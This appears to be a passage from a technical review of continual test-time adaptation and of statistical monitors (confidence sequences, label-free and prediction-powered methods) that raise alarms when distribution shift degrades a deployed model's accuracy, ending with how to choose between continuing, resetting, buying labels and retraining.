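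CTTA-T uses a teacher and a student, like CoTTA, but makes three changes. It runs uncertain inputs through the teacher several times, with different features switched off each time, and ignores inputs whose predictions differ between runs. It also sets the averaging factor α to 1 − distance, where the distance measures how much the latest inputs change the main directions of variation in the features, so the teacher follows the student more quickly when the text changes more. Finally, CTTA-T applies random restoration to the teacher instead of the student.

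CTTA-T scored less than two points above the unadapted model with that last step, and almost seven points below it without the step. On a second model, which already had extra training for robustness, the full method gained one point. CTTA-T takes about a third more time per question than the unadapted model.

These streams are more like the corrupted images than like Wild-Time. The noise, language and type of question change, but the facts and the meanings of words do not, so the source model remains a good anchor throughout. With text that changes over the years, resetting to the source model would also restore its outdated knowledge.

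## 2021–2026: telling harmful change from harmless change

Retraining a deployed model is expensive and resetting it discards useful learning, so its operator needs to know when a change in the data is harming performance. Detecting a change is not enough, because many shifts barely reduce accuracy.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives an example with two classes, each a round cloud of points with a standard deviation of 1. When the clouds' centres are four units apart and the larger class falls from 70% of the data to 30%, any reasonable test will detect the change, but the error of the classifier that was best for the old data rises only from about 2% to 3%. When the centres are two units apart, the clouds overlap more, so label frequencies matter more. The error then doubles from 13% to 26% if one class grows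 from 25% of the data to 75%, but falls to 9% if that class shrinks to 10%.

People cannot reliably judge by eye how much a change will harm a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas fed altered handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Moving the digits within the frame looked milder than blurring them or drawing zigzags across them, but of the three changes, only moving the digits consistently reduced accuracy.

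A test for any change can also miss a harmful one. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried a method that accumulates evidence of a change in the data's distribution. It did not detect a shift that had happened before monitoring began, because the data did not change after that. It also responded in much the same way to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift.

### An alarm based on error

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test for a harmful shift, one that raises the model's error by more than a set tolerance ε. If Rₖ is the error at step k, the running error after t steps is

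R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t

The alarm sounds when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

U₀ is an upper bound on the source error, calculated from labelled source examples that the model did not train on. Lₜ is a lower bound on the running error, calculated from labelled examples that arrive during use. In one simulation with 1,000 source examples, U₀ was about 2.5 points above the measured source error, and ε was five points. With a measured source error of 13%, the alarm would sound once Lₜ passed about 20.5%.

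A false alarm requires one of the two bounds to be wrong. If the probability that U₀ is too low is at most δ_S, and the probability that Lₜ is ever too high is at most δ_T, then the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This holds for any kind of shift, even when labels arrive late, as long as the examples are independent and the loss on each one has an upper limit.

### Bounds that survive repeated checks

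An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one check at a time fixed in advance, but a monitor checks repeatedly. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that testing a stable model every day at the 5% level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year. If the tests were independent, they would produce about 18 on average. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of systems that use one language model to grade another, a standard rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A test designed for continuous checking raised them on 3%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that frequent alerts lead engineers to ignore or disable their monitors.

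A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability:

P(R̄ₜ ≥ Lₜ for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ_T

One way to build the lower bound on the model's error rate uses imaginary bets. For each candidate error rate m, a gambler starts with one pound and bets that the true rate is higher than m. If the true rate is m or lower, the bets are fair or unfavorable to the gambler, so the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ_T pounds is at most δ_T. The lower bound excludes every m for which the gambler has reached that amount. This version assumes a constant error rate, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence when the data drift.

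Allowing unlimited checks requires a wider margin of error. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a formula for this margin when estimating the mean of normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1. At 95% confidence, the margin after 1,000 observations is 0.13, compared with 0.06 for an ordinary confidence interval. The ratio between the two grows very slowly, from 2.0 after 100 observations to 2.2 after a million.

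### Why slow drift delays the alarm

The running error gives old results the same weight as new ones. Suppose a model's error starts at 10% and rises by 0.1 percentage points at every step, and the tolerated increase is five points. The current error reaches 15% at step 50, but the running error reaches 15% only near step 100, when the current error is 20%.

The statistical margins delay the alarm further. If U₀ is 2.5 points too high and Lₜ is 2.5 points too low, the running error has to reach 20%, which happens near step 200, when the current error is 30%. The running error rises half as fast as the current error, so each extra point of margin allows two more points of current error before the alarm.

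The running error rises even more slowly after a long period of low error. If the model runs for 1,000 steps at 10% error before the same drift begins, the running error takes another 370 steps to reach 15%, and by then the model is wrong on 47% of its inputs.

An average over only recent results responds faster. With a window of the latest 20 steps, it reaches 15% at step 60, when the current error is 16%. But with one label per step, a window of 20 has a margin of about 27 points at 95% confidence, so the alarm would still be late. Helmbold and Long found the same trade-off between stale data and too little data in training.

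Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests detects harm. Shekhar and Ramdas develop a related method with two confidence sequences, a forward one that starts from the oldest result and a backward one that starts from the latest and works back. To detect harm, the method compares the forward sequence's upper bound with the backward sequence's lower bound, and raises an alarm when the recent error is clearly higher. The backward sequence covers every window length at once so, as with ADWIN, nobody has to choose one.

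With a forward sequence alone, Shekhar and Ramdas's bound on the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps before the change. Adding the backward sequence stops this growth but weakens the guarantee on false alarms, which then limits how often they occur rather than the chance of ever having one. With an error level of 0.001 for each sequence, the first false alarm comes after about 500 steps or more on average.

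Small changes still take a long time to detect, because halving the size of a change makes the delay about four times as long. In one simulation, the mean of a noisy signal rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 steps, and the method detected the rise 464 steps later. The theory also assumes a single abrupt change, so it gives no bound on the delay for slow drift.

### Monitoring without labels

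*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error on each input. These predictions can be inaccurate as long as they tend to rank inputs with larger errors above those with smaller ones. The monitor flags every input whose predicted error exceeds a threshold set using labelled source data.

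Suppose the monitor flags 12% of source inputs, made up of 8% that the model misclassified and 4% that it classified correctly. Later it flags 30% of inputs. If the inputs that are flagged but correctly classified still make up at most 4% of all inputs, the model must be misclassifying at least 26%. A confidence sequence for the flagged share can be used to raise an alarm when this minimum error rate gets too high.

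Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from single US states, then monitored them on data from other states and years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The alarm came, on average, about 430 people after the shift began. Treating predicted errors as real errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

Amoukou and colleagues assume a fixed model. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend the approach to models that keep adapting, using the model's own uncertainty in place of a second model. The uncertainty is 1 minus the highest class probability. For any threshold,

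error = flagged − flagged but correct + unflagged but wrong

where each term is a share of all inputs. The monitor can measure only the first term. It subtracts the share of inputs that were flagged but correct on source data, and ignores the last term. The result is a valid lower bound if, on average over the stream,

flagged but correct ≤ source share flagged but correct + unflagged but wrong

This is weaker than Amoukou and colleagues' assumption, because missed errors can offset extra false flags. In the example above, suppose 8% of the later inputs are flagged but correct and 5% are unflagged but wrong. The true error is 27%, so the bound of 26% holds. If only 1% are unflagged but wrong, the true error is 23% and the bound is too high.

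For the error rate, the assumption is equivalent to the bound being correct, so it gives no independent reason to trust the monitor. Checking the assumption requires labels from the stream.

Schirmer and colleagues tested Tent, CoTTA and two other adaptation methods, tolerating a five-point rise in error and allowing a false-alarm probability of 20%. On ImageNet photographs with the strongest Gaussian noise, the alarm sounded within 25 batches of 32 images for every method, and it also sounded on Yearbook. It did not sound on undamaged photographs or on the satellite images, where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. This fits the Wild-Time results, in which accuracy fell much further on Yearbook than on the satellite images.

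Simpler monitors did worse. One that treated uncertainty as the error rate raised a false alarm on undamaged photographs with CoTTA and missed the change on Yearbook with every method. Amoukou and colleagues' bound, adapted to the same streams, missed the severe noise for three of the five models. But two harmless streams provide little evidence about false alarms, and the guarantee assumes independent inputs, while images from a car's camera are not independent.

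### When a collapsed model is confident

Monitoring a model through its own uncertainty seems unsafe if the model can become confidently wrong. Tent lowers uncertainty by design, so a fixed uncertainty threshold would flag fewer and fewer inputs as the model got worse.

Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new threshold after every update. They run the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source examples and pick the threshold that best separates its wrong predictions from its right ones. If the model has collapsed and gives every image the same label, it is wrong on almost all the source examples too, even when it is confident. The best threshold then falls so low that the monitor flags nearly everything.

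To test this, they ran Tent on mild noise with a very high learning rate and a tolerance of 20 points, so that the noise alone would not trigger an alarm. The model soon assigned every image to one class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. With a suitable learning rate, the model kept predicting varied classes and the monitor raised no alarm.

Recalibration works in this case because collapse damages the model on source data as well as on the target, but it cannot detect errors that occur only on the target. At step 60 of the rotating clusters, the unadapted model misclassifies every current input but still classifies every source example correctly. The current inputs look exactly like the source examples, so the monitor has nothing to flag. Conversely, a model that has followed the clusters classifies every current input correctly but, from step 31, misclassifies all the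 source examples. Recalibration would then make the monitor flag every input and raise a false alarm. Old labels therefore can't be used to identify wrong predictions if the target moves away permanently.

Uncertainty also failed for two methods that adapt only a network's last layer. They rescale that layer at every step, which makes the uncertainties so similar that they hardly separate right predictions from wrong ones, and the monitor missed severe noise. The distance from each image's features to the nearest class centre gave a much tighter bound.

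Recalibration also requires a lot of computation and continued access to labelled source data. At every step, the system processes 1,000 source images in addition to the 32 new ones. Cutting the source set to 100 images caused little or no extra delay.

### A few labels and many predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid assumptions about uncertainty by buying a few labels at every step. A helper model labels the remaining inputs, and the true labels correct its mistakes. The estimated error at each step is

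η · A + (B − η · C)

- A is the deployed model's error on the unlabelled inputs, judged by the helper's labels.
- B is its error on the labelled inputs, judged by the true labels.
- C is its error on those same labelled inputs, judged by the helper's labels.

The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the helper. Suppose η = 1 and the error measured against the helper's labels is 12% on the unlabelled inputs and 10% on the labelled inputs. If the true error on the labelled inputs is 13%, the estimate is 12 + (13 − 10) = 15%. The estimate is right on average, however bad the helper is, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample of the current data.

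A bad helper can still make the estimate noisier. Suppose each step has one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs, and the true error and the error implied by the helper are both 20%. If their correlation across inputs is 0.5, setting η to 1 gives a variance 7% higher than using the label alone. The best η, 0.47, lowers the variance by 23%. Zhang and colleagues estimate the best η from the previous 60 steps. A larger η also widens the range of values the estimate can take, which widens the statistical margin, so the helper speeds up the alarm only if it reduces the variance enough to offset the wider margin.

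They tested the method with one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. The table shows the approximate step of each event.

| Test | Error passes the limit | Alarm with labels and predictions | Alarm with the same labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with increasing noise | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor raised no alarm in the first test. In the second test, better helpers led to earlier alarms. The alarm came at step 509 with the weakest language model as the helper and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest. Even with GPT-4.1, the delay was 170 steps. The method still tracks the running error, so slow drift delays its alarm too.

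*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library with a similar monitor. The monitor's false-alarm guarantee is approximate and requires enough labels in each batch for the batch's estimate to be roughly normally distributed, so one label per batch would not be enough.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm means that the error has probably exceeded the tolerance. It does not identify the cause, and each response needs something different.

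| Decision | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Evidence that the error is within the tolerance | Silence is weak evidence, because the guarantees limit false alarms and not missed ones |
| Reset | Saved source weights, and a source model that still works on current data | The reset restores outdated knowledge |
| Buy labels | A random sample of current inputs and someone to label them | The model keeps making mistakes in the meantime |
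| Retrain | Enough labels from after the change, and inputs free of faults | The new model is worse than the old one |

Buying labels first makes sense when they arrive quickly, because they help with the other three decisions. To choose between two models, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* counts only the inputs that exactly one of them gets right. If the new model wins on a of these and the old one on b, the paper adopts the new model when

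(a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1

The same comparison could be used to decide whether to reset. If the source model does better on 28 inputs and the adapted model does better on 12, the result is 2.5, which supports resetting.

The paper's rules for retraining are stricter. They require an alarm from a drift detector, labels for 70% of the training window, and a set drop in accuracy. The new model then handles a fifth of the inputs, and later all of them, with the old model kept as a backup. If labels arrive 800 steps late, the default settings require 2,690 steps before retraining and another 3,700 for the new model's trial. If the data change again within those 6,390 steps, the new model may be out of date before the trial ends.

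Whether this caution helps depends on the cost of retraining. The paper tested its rules on 13 data streams, scoring each policy by its correct predictions minus its costs. When retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the score on 11 streams. At higher costs, there were four streams where the full rules beat never retraining, retraining on a schedule and retraining at every detector alarm, each within a limited range of costs.
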